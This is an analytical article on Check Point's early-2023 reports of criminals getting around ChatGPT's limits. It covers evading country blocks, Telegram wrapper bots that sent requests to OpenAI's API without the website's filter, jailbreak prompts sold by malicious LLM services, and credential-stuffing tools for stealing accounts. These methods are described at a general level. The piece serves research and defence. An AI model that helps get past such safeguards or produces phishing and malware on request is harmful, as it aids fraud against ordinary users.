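# Check Point Research on how criminals got around ChatGPT's restrictions in early 2023

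## ChatGPT's limits in early 2023 and Check Point's reports on them

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released at the end of November 2022. It answers questions and writes prose and computer code, and within weeks members of hacking forums were discussing what they could do with it. OpenAI had limited who could open an account and what the chatbot would produce. Between January and April 2023, Check Point, an Israeli computer security company, published three short reports on people getting past those limits. The reports covered ways around OpenAI's exclusion of countries such as Russia, services that reached OpenAI's models without the ChatGPT website, and a trade in stolen accounts.

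The cases involved different products with different controls, though newspapers and technology sites tended to describe them all as "bypassing ChatGPT". It is hard to judge any of the cases without knowing what OpenAI offered at the time, and to whom.

### The website and the API

In early 2023, people could use OpenAI's models through the ChatGPT website or through the API (application programming interface), which lets a developer's own program send requests to the models. The API came first. Access to GPT-3, the language model from which ChatGPT descends, began in 2020, according to *ChatGPT frenzy sweeps China as firms scramble for home-grown options* (Ye, 2023), and OpenAI (2021) dropped the API's waiting list a year before ChatGPT appeared.

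Many businesses offer the public services built on OpenAI's API. A wrapper service passes its customers' requests to another company's model and charges for it. Ye, reporting for Reuters, found dozens of bots on the Chinese messaging app WeChat that relied on OpenAI's technology, at least one of which charged 9.99 yuan ($1.47) for 20 questions. Check Point's *Cybercriminals Bypass ChatGPT Restrictions to Generate Malicious Content* (2023) acknowledged that well-known brands also build on the API, then described criminal versions of such services.

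### Refusals and anti-abuse checks

Two different things can stop a chatbot from producing a fraudulent email. One is refusal, a model's trained habit of declining harmful requests. To train ChatGPT, OpenAI had people write sample conversations and rank alternative answers, then adjusted the model towards the kind of answer they ranked higher. OpenAI (2022) wrote at the launch that the resulting model could "reject inappropriate requests" but would still sometimes comply with harmful ones. Training builds this habit into the model, so it is present wherever the model is used.

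Anti-abuse checks are the filters, monitoring and account bans that a provider runs around a model, separate from the model's own refusals. The ChatGPT website had such a filter from the start. OpenAI used a second model, a classifier called Moderation, to "warn or block certain types of unsafe content", and expected it to miss some unsafe content and flag some safe content. OpenAI described the filter as external to the chatbot and part of the interface. Programs that call the API don't go through that interface, so a filter there doesn't check their requests.

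In a small test, Reuters asked ChatGPT for its thoughts on the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and got a disclaimer and a range of views. When Reuters put the same question to a WeChat bot built on ChatGPT, the bot returned a notice that the conversation violated rules. The bot's operator had added a check that OpenAI did not have, but operators of such wrapper services can just as easily leave checks out.

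OpenAI's 2021 content rules already prohibited using the API for malware or attempts to defraud people, and the company said that it reviewed applications before they went live and monitored for misuse. It also gave developers its Moderation filter for free. But *New and improved content moderation tooling* lists the filter's categories as sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. The list does not include malware or phishing, which uses messages that pose as a trusted sender to extract passwords or money. Criminal developers had no reason to screen requests, and even a developer who ran every request through the filter would have had no dedicated check for the two abuses that most concerned Check Point.

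Check Point judged in February that the API had "very few if any anti-abuse measures in place". Its researchers were working from outside OpenAI, so they could see that a request went through but not whether OpenAI had logged it or would later close the account.

### Which model the API served

OpenAI's API did not offer ChatGPT's model until 1 March 2023. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Using the ChatGPT Model through API*, a programmer who could not find it in the list of available models got the reply "ChatGPT is not available via API… yet." The Decoder's *OpenAI just opened ChatGPT-API* (2023) gives the release date and notes that until then even paying subscribers could use ChatGPT only through the web interface. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* describes the new offering, gpt-3.5-turbo, as "the same model used in the ChatGPT product". It cost $0.002 per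 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a tenth of the price of the existing GPT-3.5 models.

So the people Check Point described in February were using a model other than ChatGPT. Rappler, citing the technology site Ars Technica, identified it as text-davinci-003. Check Point called it a GPT-3 model, while others classed it as GPT-3.5. The labels overlap because the 3.5 series is an update of GPT-3. In a Microsoft forum thread of 30 January 2023, *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?*, a respondent copied OpenAI's index of the 3.5 series, which included text-davinci-003, and explained that OpenAI had made ChatGPT by further training a model from the same series. The two models were therefore closely related, but ChatGPT had its own additional round of training on dialogue.

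The people in the February cases were therefore sending requests to a different model, with whatever refusals that model had, by a route that lacked the website's filter. None of them had switched off ChatGPT's refusals. Press coverage left out most of this. TechRadar's headline was *ChatGPT is again being used to create malicious content*. Packet Storm ran a text about text-davinci-003 under the title *Hackers Are Selling A Service That Bypasses ChatGPT Restrictions On Malware*. Digital Trends went further in *Great, hackers are now using ChatGPT to create malware*, describing bots that could "infiltrate" the API and "alter its code". Nothing in Check Point's account supports this, since the bots only sent requests, as any customer's program does. Check Point is partly to blame for the confusion, because it put "Bypass ChatGPT Restrictions" in its own title.

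This confusion can lead people to the wrong fix. If OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse more firmly in February, a bot running on text-davinci-003 would have worked as before. From March, developers could choose ChatGPT's own model. Bots built on it had the model's refusals, but still not the website's filter.

### Who could register, and who could pay

OpenAI decided country by country who could open an account. In February 2023, Ye reported that it accepted no sign-ups from mainland China, Hong Kong, Iran, Russia or parts of Africa. In January, Dirks had also listed Egypt and Ukraine in *Russian Hackers Attempting to Use ChatGPT for Malicious Use*. According to Digital Trends, Ukraine was blocked because OpenAI could not exclude Russian-occupied Crimea separately. The block in China was OpenAI's, as the Chinese government had not yet blocked ChatGPT. OpenAI told Reuters only that conditions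 in certain countries made it "difficult or impossible" to offer the service in line with its mission. The 2026 version of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* includes Egypt, and Ukraine "with certain exceptions", but still omits Russia, China and Iran.

OpenAI enforced the block through the user's internet address, phone number and payment card. Check Point's *Russian Hackers Attempt to Bypass OpenAI's Restrictions for Malicious Use of ChatGPT* describes forum members discussing these three controls. Everyone had to verify a phone number; OpenAI's *Phone only signups*, a much later help page, refers to "the older days when phone verification was required at signup". Freedom House noted in early 2023 that the number had to come from one of a limited set of countries, and an early OpenAI help article, *Why am I not receiving my phone verification code?*, ruled out landlines and internet-based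 numbers. The requirement was not only meant to keep out Russians. Android Authority explained it as a defence against spammers and automated sign-ups, and added that ChatGPT asked for no credit card. Check Point overstated the restrictions when it wrote that a user in Russia had to get past all three controls to reach ChatGPT, because the card mattered only for someone who wanted to pay.

The API officially had the same geographic limits, since OpenAI had opened it in 2021 to developers "in supported countries". In practice, Ye found that OpenAI's models were "relatively accessible" in China in February 2023 and that Chinese firms were building them into consumer products, some through proxy tools and others through existing partnerships with Microsoft. OpenAI did not act against API traffic from China until 2024, a move that GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* describes as closing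 a back door. The phone verification requirement has since moved from ChatGPT to the API. According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, ChatGPT users in 2026 generally do not need to verify a number, but developers must do so to create their first API key, the credential that identifies a program to OpenAI.

In January 2023, customers could pay OpenAI for text only through its API, which charged by the token. Tech Monitor noted that month that ChatGPT was a free research preview. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Plus* (2023), the $20-a-month ChatGPT Plus subscription, which Check Point calls a "Premium" account, went on sale on 1 February and reached customers outside the United States on 10 February.

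Check Point's January report includes a forum post whose writer asks how best to use a stolen payment card to pay for an "upgraded user" on OpenAI. This was almost certainly a paid API account, since Check Point's caption describes the writer as someone who wanted access to the API, and ChatGPT Plus did not yet exist. Cybersecurity Help's *Russian hackers attempt to bypass ChatGPT’s restrictions for malicious use* (2023) summarised the report on 16 January. On 11 January, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman had announced work on a professional version, but the first sightings of an offer, at $42 a month, came on 21 January, and The Decoder's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Pro for $42 per month* (2023) could not verify them.

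### Check Point Research and its first two reports

Check Point Research, the research division of Check Point Software Technologies, monitors forums where criminals advertise services and trade advice. Its analysts publish screenshots of what they find and sometimes examine the code that members post. This evidence shows what offenders offer one another and at what price, which OpenAI's own logs cannot show. It is a poor guide to scale because forum posts are often advertisements or boasts, Check Point chose which ones to show, and its reports from these months give no count of buyers or victims.

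The parent company also sells protection against the threats that the division describes. In the statement that accompanied the April report, reproduced in GDN Online's *ChatGPT40 enters market for stolen premium accounts*, threat intelligence manager Sergey Shykevich mentioned Check Point's ThreatCloud product just before warning that criminals were early adopters of AI. Check Point Research's *Exploring the State of AI in Cyber Security* (2025) drew on data from another of the company's products, GenAI Protect, as well as the division's reading of the dark web. This commercial motive is a reason to rely more on the company's screenshots than on phrases such as "fast-growing interest", for which it supplied no figures.

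The division's work on ChatGPT began with its own experiment. On 19 December 2022, in *OpwnAI*, Ben-Moshe, Gekker and Cohen (2022) set out to assemble a complete attack without writing any code themselves. ChatGPT produced a phishing email that impersonated a hosting company. A check around the model warned that the content might violate OpenAI's policy, but the model did not refuse the request. Over several rounds of requests, ChatGPT then wrote code for a malicious attachment. Codex, an OpenAI model that turns plain English into program code, produced the software that would give an attacker control of the victim's computer. This first experiment also used the API, through a program that sent English instructions to Codex and ran whatever code came back. Ben-Moshe and colleagues conceded that simple defensive procedures would stop their attack, and they also had Codex write two small tools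 for defenders.

Whether real criminals were doing anything similar was the question for Check Point Research's *OPWNAI* (2023), published on 6 January. It presents three forum cases:

- On 21 December a member known as USDoD posted an encryption script, called it the first script he had ever created, and confirmed that OpenAI's technology had helped him finish it. Check Point judged that someone could turn it into ransomware after fixing its faults.
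- On 29 December another member described using ChatGPT to recreate published malware, and shared a basic infostealer, malware that copies saved passwords and other data from an infected device; this one collected common types of document.
- On New Year's Eve a third thread showed how to build a marketplace for illegal goods with ChatGPT's help. The code on display merely fetched cryptocurrency prices.

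Check Point examined the infostealer and found that it did what its author claimed, but there is only his word that ChatGPT helped write it. The company also concluded that "many" of the criminals using OpenAI had no development skills at all, which is a lot to draw from these cases. USDoD fits that description, but Check Point itself calls the infostealer's author "tech-oriented" and thinks he was posting to instruct less capable people. It was more careful elsewhere, calling the tools "pretty basic" and saying it was too early to decide whether ChatGPT would become a favourite of the dark web.

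At that point evasion was hardly necessary. In a statement that Packet Storm carried in February, Check Point said that through December and January the website would still produce malware and phishing emails after a little basic repetition. By 7 February it was reporting that ChatGPT declined such requests, and that forum members were looking for other ways in. Its three reports on evasion appeared in this order:

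- January 2023, no later than the 16th: Check Point on Russian forum discussions of how to get past the country block.
- 7 February 2023: Check Point on Telegram bots and a script that used the API in place of the ChatGPT website.
- April 2023, no later than the 17th, when Check Point Research's *Threat Intelligence News* (2023) listed it: Check Point's *New ChatGPT4.0 Concerns*, on the trade in stolen ChatGPT accounts, especially Plus accounts.

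## Forum evidence on country blocks and stolen accounts

Check Point's January report consists of three screenshots and a few paragraphs of comment. The first screenshot shows the Russian criminal's question about paying OpenAI with a stolen card. The second shows a forum discussion of the country block. The third concerns Russian online services that receive text messages for customers, a business Check Point calls "semi-legal". Tutorials on these services explained how to use them to register with ChatGPT.

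Sergey Shykevich, Check Point's threat intelligence manager, said that OpenAI's country block was "not extremely difficult" to bypass and that Russian hackers were already discussing and checking ways to do it. The comments appear without a named speaker on Check Point's own page, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hackers Try to Bypass ChatGPT's Restrictions For Malicious Purposes* attributes them to him.

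Check Point saw people discussing the block. It also wrote that it had examples of use, apparently of people registering through the text-message services, but it did not describe them. The screenshots show no phishing emails, malware or other ChatGPT output. Check Point inferred that these people were bringing ChatGPT into their daily criminal work, and it signaled the inference with "we believe" and "most likely". The tutorials are especially weak evidence of criminal intent because OpenAI had blocked everyone in Russia, so a student who wanted help with an essay also needed an acceptable phone number.

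News reports changed some of these details. Check Point's caption describes one criminal asking about a stolen card, but Infosecurity Magazine referred to "various individuals" and Tech Monitor to "a group from Russia".

*I, Chatbot* (2023), published on 26 January by another security company, Recorded Future, also describes an influx of forum members who wanted OpenAI accounts that nobody could trace to them, and mentions tutorials for people in Russia and neighbouring countries. One member of XSS, a Russian-language forum, wanted access to the API and complained that OpenAI would not accept a Russian phone number for verification. The block was evidently stopping some people, at least until they found help. Shykevich's opinion is plausible given how openly the tutorials circulated, but Check Point did not report testing the block itself, and it had no figures for how many people tried to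 get past it or succeeded.

### Why a blocked user would want someone else's account

A person who cannot register can still use an account somebody else registered. The original owner has already verified a phone number, and if the account has ChatGPT Plus, somebody has already paid with a card that OpenAI accepts. A buyer in Russia or Iran would therefore avoid two of OpenAI's three controls but still face the check on internet addresses. Check Point slightly overstated the case when it wrote in April that stolen Plus accounts let criminals get around the country block.

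Country blocks are only one source of demand for stolen accounts. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2025* (2025) adds that these accounts let criminals exceed usage limits and work anonymously. Price matters too, even to people who could register normally. *Free tokens for sale*, a 2026 study by the login software company Okta, lists both cost and country restrictions among the reasons people buy unofficial access to AI models. Chinese-language offers appeared to outnumber English-language ones in that market, which suggests that country restrictions create a good deal of the demand. However, Okta studied a much larger market three years later, and Check Point had no similar evidence on where buyers lived in 2023.

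### The trade that Check Point described in April

Criminals have long sold stolen logins for banks, social media, dating sites and email. According to Check Point, discussion and trade of ChatGPT accounts increased from March 2023, with a focus on Plus accounts. It found four kinds of activity:

- Some forum members published stolen logins for free.
- Others sold stolen Plus accounts.
- Some offered tools for breaking into accounts by testing large lists of email addresses and passwords.
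- One service opened new Plus accounts for its customers, most likely, in Check Point's view, with stolen payment cards.

Check Point says people gave away stolen ChatGPT accounts partly to promote their other services or the tools they used to steal accounts. In its example, someone gave away four Plus accounts. Check Point concluded from the layout of the logins that they came from an automated password checker. That is a reasonable judgement for analysts who see many such lists, but an outsider can't check it. Two years later, Check Point Research showed a post giving away the logins of 400 ChatGPT accounts.

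The password checkers perform credential stuffing, in which software tries email and password pairs leaked from other websites on a new site. This works because people reuse passwords. Check Point also calls this "bruteforcing", though that word usually means guessing passwords from scratch. One seller offered a file that adapted a general-purpose testing program to OpenAI's login page. Another, who went by "gpt4" and dealt only in ChatGPT-related fraud, sold accounts and a similar file for a different program.

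Check Point put the first tool's speed at 50 to 200 checks a minute. Running nonstop, it would check 72,000 to 288,000 pairs a day and finish a list of a million in about three and a half days to two weeks, which is fast enough to be worth a criminal's time. Check Point gives no success rate, so it's unclear how many of the pairs would open an account. It also doesn't report running the tool or say how often OpenAI's defences would have stopped it.

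Someone who took over a ChatGPT account could read the owner's recent queries as well as use the subscription. Those queries, which ChatGPT stored, might include personal information or details of an employer's products and processes. Check Point raised this risk just after Italy had banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The risk follows from how the product worked, but Check Point did not identify anyone whose queries a thief had read or used.

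### The "lifetime" subscription

On 20 March an English-speaking seller began advertising lifetime access to ChatGPT Plus for $59.99, with satisfaction guaranteed. Lifetime access to an account shared with another buyer cost $24.99. OpenAI charged $20 a month, so the unshared offer cost about as much as three months of a regular subscription.

A seller who paid for the subscription would lose money on these terms, so either somebody else was paying or the account was not going to last. By the third month the seller would have paid OpenAI $60, one cent more than the customer paid, and every later month would cost another $20. Two customers sharing an account at $24.99 each would bring in $49.98, which would also run out in the third month.

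Check Point favoured the first explanation, that the seller was paying with compromised cards. It compared the seller to underground travel agencies, where criminals also sell far below the normal price. At least one criminal had the same idea, since someone had asked in January about paying OpenAI with a stolen card.

But the price is equally consistent with a simple swindle, in which the seller pays for one month, keeps the remaining $39.99 and disappears. Check Point notes that a number of forum users had left positive feedback and vouched for the service. This makes it more likely that customers received something, but we cannot tell from the feedback who paid for the subscriptions. The advertisement was at most four weeks old when Check Point's report came out, so even the first customers' subscriptions had not yet come up for a second monthly payment.

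Okta's later research gives two more reasons for caution. It found sellers offering AI access at 70 to 90 per cent below the official price, and one of them attributed the discount to the free credits that cloud companies give new customers. These credits pay for API use and would not have covered a Plus subscription, but they show that a very low price does not necessarily mean a stolen card. Okta also found a seller who charged $40 in cryptocurrency for an account on an AI video service and falsely claimed that it would become a "paid membership" after the free trial. The seller had a history of defrauding customers.

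Check Point's stolen-card explanation is a sensible guess, but neither of its reports shows a stolen card being accepted. If the guess is right, the main victims of this service were cardholders and OpenAI. The seller opened each account with an email address that the customer supplied, so there was no previous owner whose queries could be read.

### Counts from infostealer logs

Check Point's April report gave no total for the stolen accounts. Two months later Group-IB (2023), a security company based in Singapore, reported 101,134 infected devices with saved ChatGPT logins between June 2022 and May 2023, a much larger number than any in Check Point's report. It found them by searching the "logs" for sale on criminal marketplaces, which are bundles of data that infostealers copy from infected devices. The monthly number of logs peaked at 26,802 in May 2023. Group-IB (2024) then reported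 more than 130,000 for June to October 2023, with a new peak of 33,080 in October.

These figures cover a different kind of theft from the one Check Point found, so they do not show the size of the market it reported. Credential stuffing uses passwords from other sites and succeeds only where someone has reused one. An infostealer copies the ChatGPT password itself from the victim's browser, so a unique password is no protection. Group-IB writes that infostealers "work non-selectively", so the thief may have had no interest in ChatGPT. As more people saved a ChatGPT password in their browsers, more of those passwords would turn up in the logs even if criminals' interest stayed the same. Group-IB took the rising numbers as a sign of the chatbot's growing popularity.

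The first count also begins almost six months before ChatGPT existed. According to SC Media's *ChatGPT credentials snagged by infostealers on 225K infected devices*, Group-IB found just under 96,000 infected hosts from January to May 2023. If Group-IB counted the same way both times, only about 5,000 of the original 101,134 devices date from 2022, so the early start makes little difference. Group-IB does not explain the earliest cases, but some of those devices may have held logins for OpenAI's API, which was already open to developers.

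A more serious problem is that Group-IB's headline announced more than 100,000 compromised accounts, while its text counts devices. A device may hold logins for several accounts, and the same account may appear on two devices. The owner may also have changed the password since. Group-IB also does not separate Plus accounts from free ones, although Check Point's warning focused on Plus accounts.

Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* shows that a collection of stolen data can yield far fewer working accounts than its size suggests. In August 2026 Okta examined logs from 5,871 infected machines, which a vendor had released for free to attract subscribers. They contained 561 distinct login tokens (files that keep a user signed in) for the AI company Anthropic, but only 164 had not yet expired. More than nine in ten of the Google tokens had not expired. Passwords do not expire in the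 same way, so these proportions do not apply to Group-IB's counts, but they do make it unsafe to assume that every login in a log still works.

Infostealers were still exposing ChatGPT credentials in 2025. IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026* (2026) reports over 300,000 that year, or about 25,000 a month. Group-IB found a similar rate of 22,500 logs a month between January and October 2023, though the two companies may well be counting different things.

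It remains unclear which kind of theft supplied most of the accounts on sale. Check Point Research called credential stuffing the most popular method in 2025. In Axios' *AI accounts become the new attack surface* (2026), Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike instead stressed infostealers, and said that criminals had been using them to steal and resell AI logins since ChatGPT became popular in late 2022. Neither gave comparable figures. Check Point reported an increase from March 2023 but did not say that the trade began then, so its account is compatible with Meyers's date.

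### How much interest the forums showed

Kaspersky (2024) came closer to measuring the trade in ChatGPT accounts that Check Point had described, because it counted advertisements. The Russian security company found about 3,000 posts in 2023 that offered accounts on the dark web and in Telegram channels. Some offered stolen accounts, and others promoted services that registered new ones in bulk. Sellers repeated certain posts across several channels, so there were fewer separate offers. Kaspersky also found nearly 3,000 other posts about using ChatGPT and similar models for illegal purposes.

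The security company Sophos found a similar pattern in late 2023, but on a much smaller scale. For *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, its researchers read through four prominent forums, two in Russian and two in English. On two of them, they found fewer than 100 posts about AI, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies over a comparable period. Many of the AI posts advertised stolen ChatGPT accounts, especially on Breach Forums, which specialises in leaked data.

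Sophos could not tell who was buying the accounts, or why. It suggested that buyers might read the owner's old queries, run new ones, or try the same password on other services, which would not require using ChatGPT. Sophos also warned that the four forums it studied did not represent all criminals and that there might be busier discussions in less visible places. A year later, Sophos' follow-up, *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train yet*, found that one prominent Russian-language forum had fewer than 150 posts about AI models in twelve months, compared with more than 1,000 about cryptocurrency.

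Recorded Future's numbers from January 2023 look more alarming, but they are compatible with ChatGPT being a small share of the conversation on any one forum. In the first two months after ChatGPT's release, the company found about 1,582 references to criminals discussing or sharing code that ChatGPT had written and that others could use in malware. It searched a wide range of forums and other closed sources, whereas Sophos counted posts on individual forums, and it gave no figure for another topic to compare with. It also thought that most threads about ChatGPT-written malware were speculation, and that most of the people in them probably had little technical skill and were looking for information.

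Forum interest in AI has since grown. In 2026, Sophos' *AI in the underground* described AI as a prominent topic, with forum members selling shared accounts and brokered access to several companies' models. Sophos had not validated many of the claims it saw there. Two of the sellers were new to the marketplaces, yet other members quickly endorsed them, which is another reason not to rely heavily on the favourable reviews of the lifetime subscription.

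### What a screenshot can establish

A screenshot of an advertisement shows that someone made an offer, but not that the goods worked. Recorded Future looked at the code behind one offer, a supposed ChatGPT-written bot for inflating play counts on a music service, and found only a basic request to the service's API. It believed that some sellers were using the excitement about ChatGPT to cheat beginners who could not tell whether code was useful.

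Publicity can also distort what people post. According to Recorded Future, two people used press and research coverage of their posts to raise their standing on the forum. One was USDoD, the forum member whose encryption script Check Point had featured on 6 January. Security companies that publish such posts may encourage more of them.

An advertisement does not show how many buyers or victims there were, or what the buyers did with their purchases. Someone in a blocked country who wanted ChatGPT for schoolwork could have answered the same advertisement as someone who wanted it for fraud.

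Check Point's evidence about the lifetime subscription was a price list and some positive reviews. Researchers can sometimes learn more in other ways. Okta dealt directly with sellers and found that one reseller of access to Anthropic's models had accidentally exposed a page listing 881 users, 872 of them active.

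## Tests of the bots and scripts that used OpenAI's API

For its report of 7 February 2023, Check Point tried a bot on the messaging app Telegram. Anyone could send the bot a request and read the answer. Check Point did not report trying any of the stolen accounts it described in April.

### The bot and the script

A Telegram bot is an automated account that people message like any other user. This one passed each message to OpenAI's API and returned the model's answer in the chat. Its seller advertised it on an underground forum as having no limitations or restrictions. The first 20 queries were free, then customers paid $5.50 per 100. They did not need an OpenAI account, so the bot would also have suited people in Russia who could not register for one. Check Point had seen Russian criminals interested in connecting the API to their own Telegram channels.

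According to CPS-VO's *Cybercriminals Bypass OpenAI's Restrictions on Malicious Use*, a research community's summary of a news report, Check Point's researchers asked the bot for a phishing email impersonating a bank and a script that uploads PDF files to a server. The bot produced both.

The email is the better evidence, because Check Point also showed that the ChatGPT website refused to write a phishing email impersonating a bank. The script is more ambiguous. Check Point presented it as malware, and a thief could use it to copy documents from someone else's computer, but an office might use the same few lines to back up its files. Even a provider with strict anti-abuse checks might have allowed the request.

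Another forum member had shared a basic script that sent requests straight to the API. Anyone with an API key could run it without paying the bot's seller. The script only skipped the website, as every program that uses the API does, although Check Point described it as bypassing OpenAI's anti-abuse restrictions. OpenAI published a short example of such a request when it announced its new model in March.

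The two answers show that a customer of the bot could get an email that the website would not write. They don't show how often anyone used the bot this way, or whether anyone sent such an email to a victim or made money from one.

Two requests are also too few to support Check Point's wider claim that the API had "very few if any anti-abuse measures". Officially, OpenAI still reviewed applications before they went live. It did not announce the end of that review until 1 March, when it said better automated monitoring had made this possible. The bot's seller had either ignored the review or got through it undetected.

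### What the seller could earn

OpenAI's prices give a rough idea of the seller's margin. The price the company announced in March for gpt-3.5-turbo implies that the older GPT-3.5 models cost about $0.02 per 1,000 tokens. If a request and its answer came to 500 tokens, or somewhat under 400 words, OpenAI would have charged the seller 1 cent for a query that cost the customer 5.5 cents. A block of 100 queries would then have cost the seller $1 and left a profit of $4.50, and each new customer's free queries would have cost the seller 20 cents.

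This is only an illustration, since nobody outside the business knows how long the exchanges were. Code can run much longer than an email, and the seller would have made no profit on an exchange of 2,750 tokens. A seller who paid OpenAI with a stolen card would have had no costs.

The Telegram bot was not especially expensive. The WeChat bot that Reuters found that same month charged people in China about 7 cents a question for ordinary access. Wrapper services could evidently make money from customers who had no criminal purpose, so the price alone is weak evidence of what the Telegram bot's customers wanted.

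### A systematic study of later services

Check Point had tested one bot with two requests. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024), all at Indiana University Bloomington, tried to find and test as many such services as they could. They collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums, covering 30 November 2022 to 12 October 2023. They used 145 search terms related to language models, filtered the results with GPT-4, and checked the remaining listings by hand. Only 25 listings offered AI services for crime. These came from 11 sellers and advertised 14 different services.

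The earliest of the 25 listings dates from 12 April 2023, so Check Point's February bot is not among them. The bot's forum may not have been one of the nine, or the listing may have disappeared before the researchers looked. The search missed at least this one service, and probably others that sellers promoted only in private channels. But the trade was small in 2023 even if the researchers missed several times as many services as they found.

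The researchers obtained nine of the 14 services, buying seven and getting two as free samples. One seller became suspicious when they asked about his product's capabilities and refused to deal with them. They paid for three other services in cryptocurrency but never received access, although the sellers' websites promised to email it automatically. Forum members complained of similar treatment.

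### Which models the services ran on

Lin and colleagues identified the model behind each service by reading its code, watching its network traffic or looking at the page that hosted it. They were less sure about three services, so they trained a classifier to recognise which of six models had written an answer. The classifier had a precision and recall of 0.87 in tests, and its results for the three services matched the other evidence.

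Three of the nine services ran on OpenAI's Davinci models, the family that includes text-davinci-003. The researchers had the source code of two of these services, and it added no special instructions to the customer's request. The sellers had only connected their customers to the API, as the bot in Check Point's report apparently did. This supports Check Point's diagnosis, since months after its report a plain request for malware sent to a Davinci model through the API still usually got an answer.

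Three other services ran on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained to refuse such requests. Two of them added a jailbreak prompt, text meant to get around a model's refusals. Another service used a publicly downloadable model that did not involve OpenAI. The last two products were essentially jailbreak prompts, which their sellers offered in exchange for a forum's own tokens.

Lin and colleagues put 31 requests to each of the nine services three times. They took the requests from the sellers' advertisements, so the tasks were ones the sellers had chosen to show off. They then counted how many answers contained what they had asked for, and how much of the code would compile, meaning that a computer could at least process it as a valid program. The figures below group the services by what they ran on.

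| What the service ran on | Services | Answers containing code | Answers with code that compiled | Answers containing an email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Davinci models | 3 | 89–100% | 52–65% | 100% |
| OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | 3 | 14–78% | 5–67% | 7–100% |
| A downloadable model | 1 | 90% | 21% | 100% |
| Jailbreak prompts sold on their own | 2 | 24–52% | 11–29% | 7–53% |

All six services reached OpenAI's models without the ChatGPT website. The three that used the older Davinci models were far more reliable and almost always produced something, whereas results from the three on GPT-3.5 varied widely. The best GPT-3.5 service, which used a jailbreak prompt, produced code in 78 per cent of its answers. The other service with a jailbreak prompt did so in 14 per cent, less often than the service for which the researchers identified no such prompt. With only three services in each group, differences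 in how the sellers set them up could explain part of the gap. An answer without code is also not necessarily a refusal.

These results suggest that the choice of model mattered at least as much as the API, which Check Point had blamed. GPT-3.5 refused many requests even without the website's filter. After March 2023, sellers had to choose between the older models and GPT-3.5, which refused more but cost a tenth as much. One service that used Davinci charged $0.78 for 50 messages, or about 1.6 cents each. At the older models' implied price, it would have lost money on any exchange longer than 780 tokens.

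Jailbreak prompts could still get past refusals, though. Lin and colleagues tested publicly available prompts on GPT-3.5 through the API and kept 96 that still worked, out of a collection of 744. Most had stopped working or had never worked, but a seller needs only one that does. Some of the code from the paid services closely resembled what these free prompts produced. In one example the two programs were identical except for their comments, so the customer was paying for code he could have generated with a free prompt from a public website.

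The study also covered 198 free chatbots that people had set up for malicious purposes on two public hosting platforms. GPT-3.5 powered 174 of them. The researchers counted a chatbot as malicious only if it gave a useful answer to at least one harmful request. Even so, when they asked these chatbots for phishing websites, about half the answers were refusals on ethical grounds.

### How good the output was

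Because a program that compiles may still be useless to a criminal, Lin and colleagues tested whether the nine services could exploit two known security flaws in a system for running call centres. The services produced 50 programs, of which 22 compiled. The researchers ran these against a vulnerable copy of the system, and none worked. Five contained an attack of the right general type. More than a third merely printed a description of the flaw, and as many downloaded the web page about it.

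The programs did slightly better against a deliberately insecure training website. The researchers tried these 22 programs on it, along with another 17 written for a third flaw, and seven succeeded. Those seven were basic attacks of a well-known kind, which worked because the site had been left open to them. The services could give a buyer a textbook example but could not adapt it to a real system.

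The services' phishing emails also performed poorly. In an online experiment, 83 American adults looked at a mixture of phishing emails from the services, ordinary phishing emails written before GPT-3.5 came out, and genuine emails. They identified 78 per cent of the services' emails as phishing, against 69 per cent of the ordinary ones. The gap was wider for phishing websites, where they identified 73 per cent of the services' sites and 58 per cent of the ordinary ones.

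These readers were unusually suspicious, and wrongly judged more than a third of the genuine emails to be phishing. They also saw no sender addresses or web addresses, which often reveal a fraud. More importantly, the services' emails came from just five requests in the sellers' advertisements. About three quarters of these emails urgently demanded personal information, compared with 30 per cent of the ordinary phishing emails, and readers said that this familiar trick made them suspicious. A criminal who asked for something subtler might have got a more convincing email. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how well the advertised examples worked than of how well the models could write at their best.

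Nearly all the code that compiled also passed a widely used antivirus scanning service. But when two security professionals reviewed 30 of the undetected programs, they found that 26 had a malicious function, such as deleting files or stealing browser cookies. Scanners are better at recognising malware they have seen before, and this code was new. The spam filter did better, and for eight of the nine services, no more than 27 per cent of the answers were readable emails that got past it.

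Lin and colleagues then looked for the services' output in real attacks. They searched the scanning service's records for copies of the malicious code and compared the services' phishing material with 71 real emails and 36,343 real web pages collected since November 2022. They found no match. This is weak evidence that criminals were not using the services, because a model can word the same email differently each time, and the malware search would have missed a program that differed by a single character. The researchers acknowledged the small number of requests and the limited public data.

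### Who was paying

Lin and colleagues identified two cryptocurrency addresses belonging to the best-known service and traced 84 payments to them, totaling $28,325, between 20 July and 12 September 2023. At most 84 customers therefore paid through these addresses.

It is hard to tell what the buyers received, since this was one of the three services that took the researchers' money and gave them nothing. The payments also don't fit its advertised price of €109 a month well, as the 27 Bitcoin payments averaged $992 and the 57 Ethereum payments averaged $27. Lin and colleagues wrote that they had checked the amounts against the seller's prices, so he may have sold other packages. The income shows that people were willing to pay for an AI without restrictions, but it does not show that they got a useful one.

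Krebs on Security (2023) reported in August that the service's creator, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, had begun adding restrictions after customers tried to use it for ransomware and phishing. He said the service was turning into "a more controlled environment". He later closed the project, blaming media pressure.

Ten of the 25 listings had feedback, and four services, including all three that used Davinci, kept receiving positive reviews. This fits the researchers' finding that these three were among the more reliable. Price did not indicate quality. A GPT-3.5 service that charged $120 a month did worse on almost every measure than a Davinci service that cost $10.

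### Criminal use since 2023

Later research found little sign that such services became important to criminals. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), Hughes, Collier and Thomas searched a large archive of cybercrime forums, found 97,895 threads from November 2022 to December 2025 that mentioned AI, and analysed about 3,200 of them closely. Many people advertised AI services for crime or asked for free access to them, but very few discussed whether the services were useful. Beginners got more from ready-made scripts, which were already plentiful. Successful criminals may not discuss their methods on a forum, but sellers had good reason to publicise satisfied customers.

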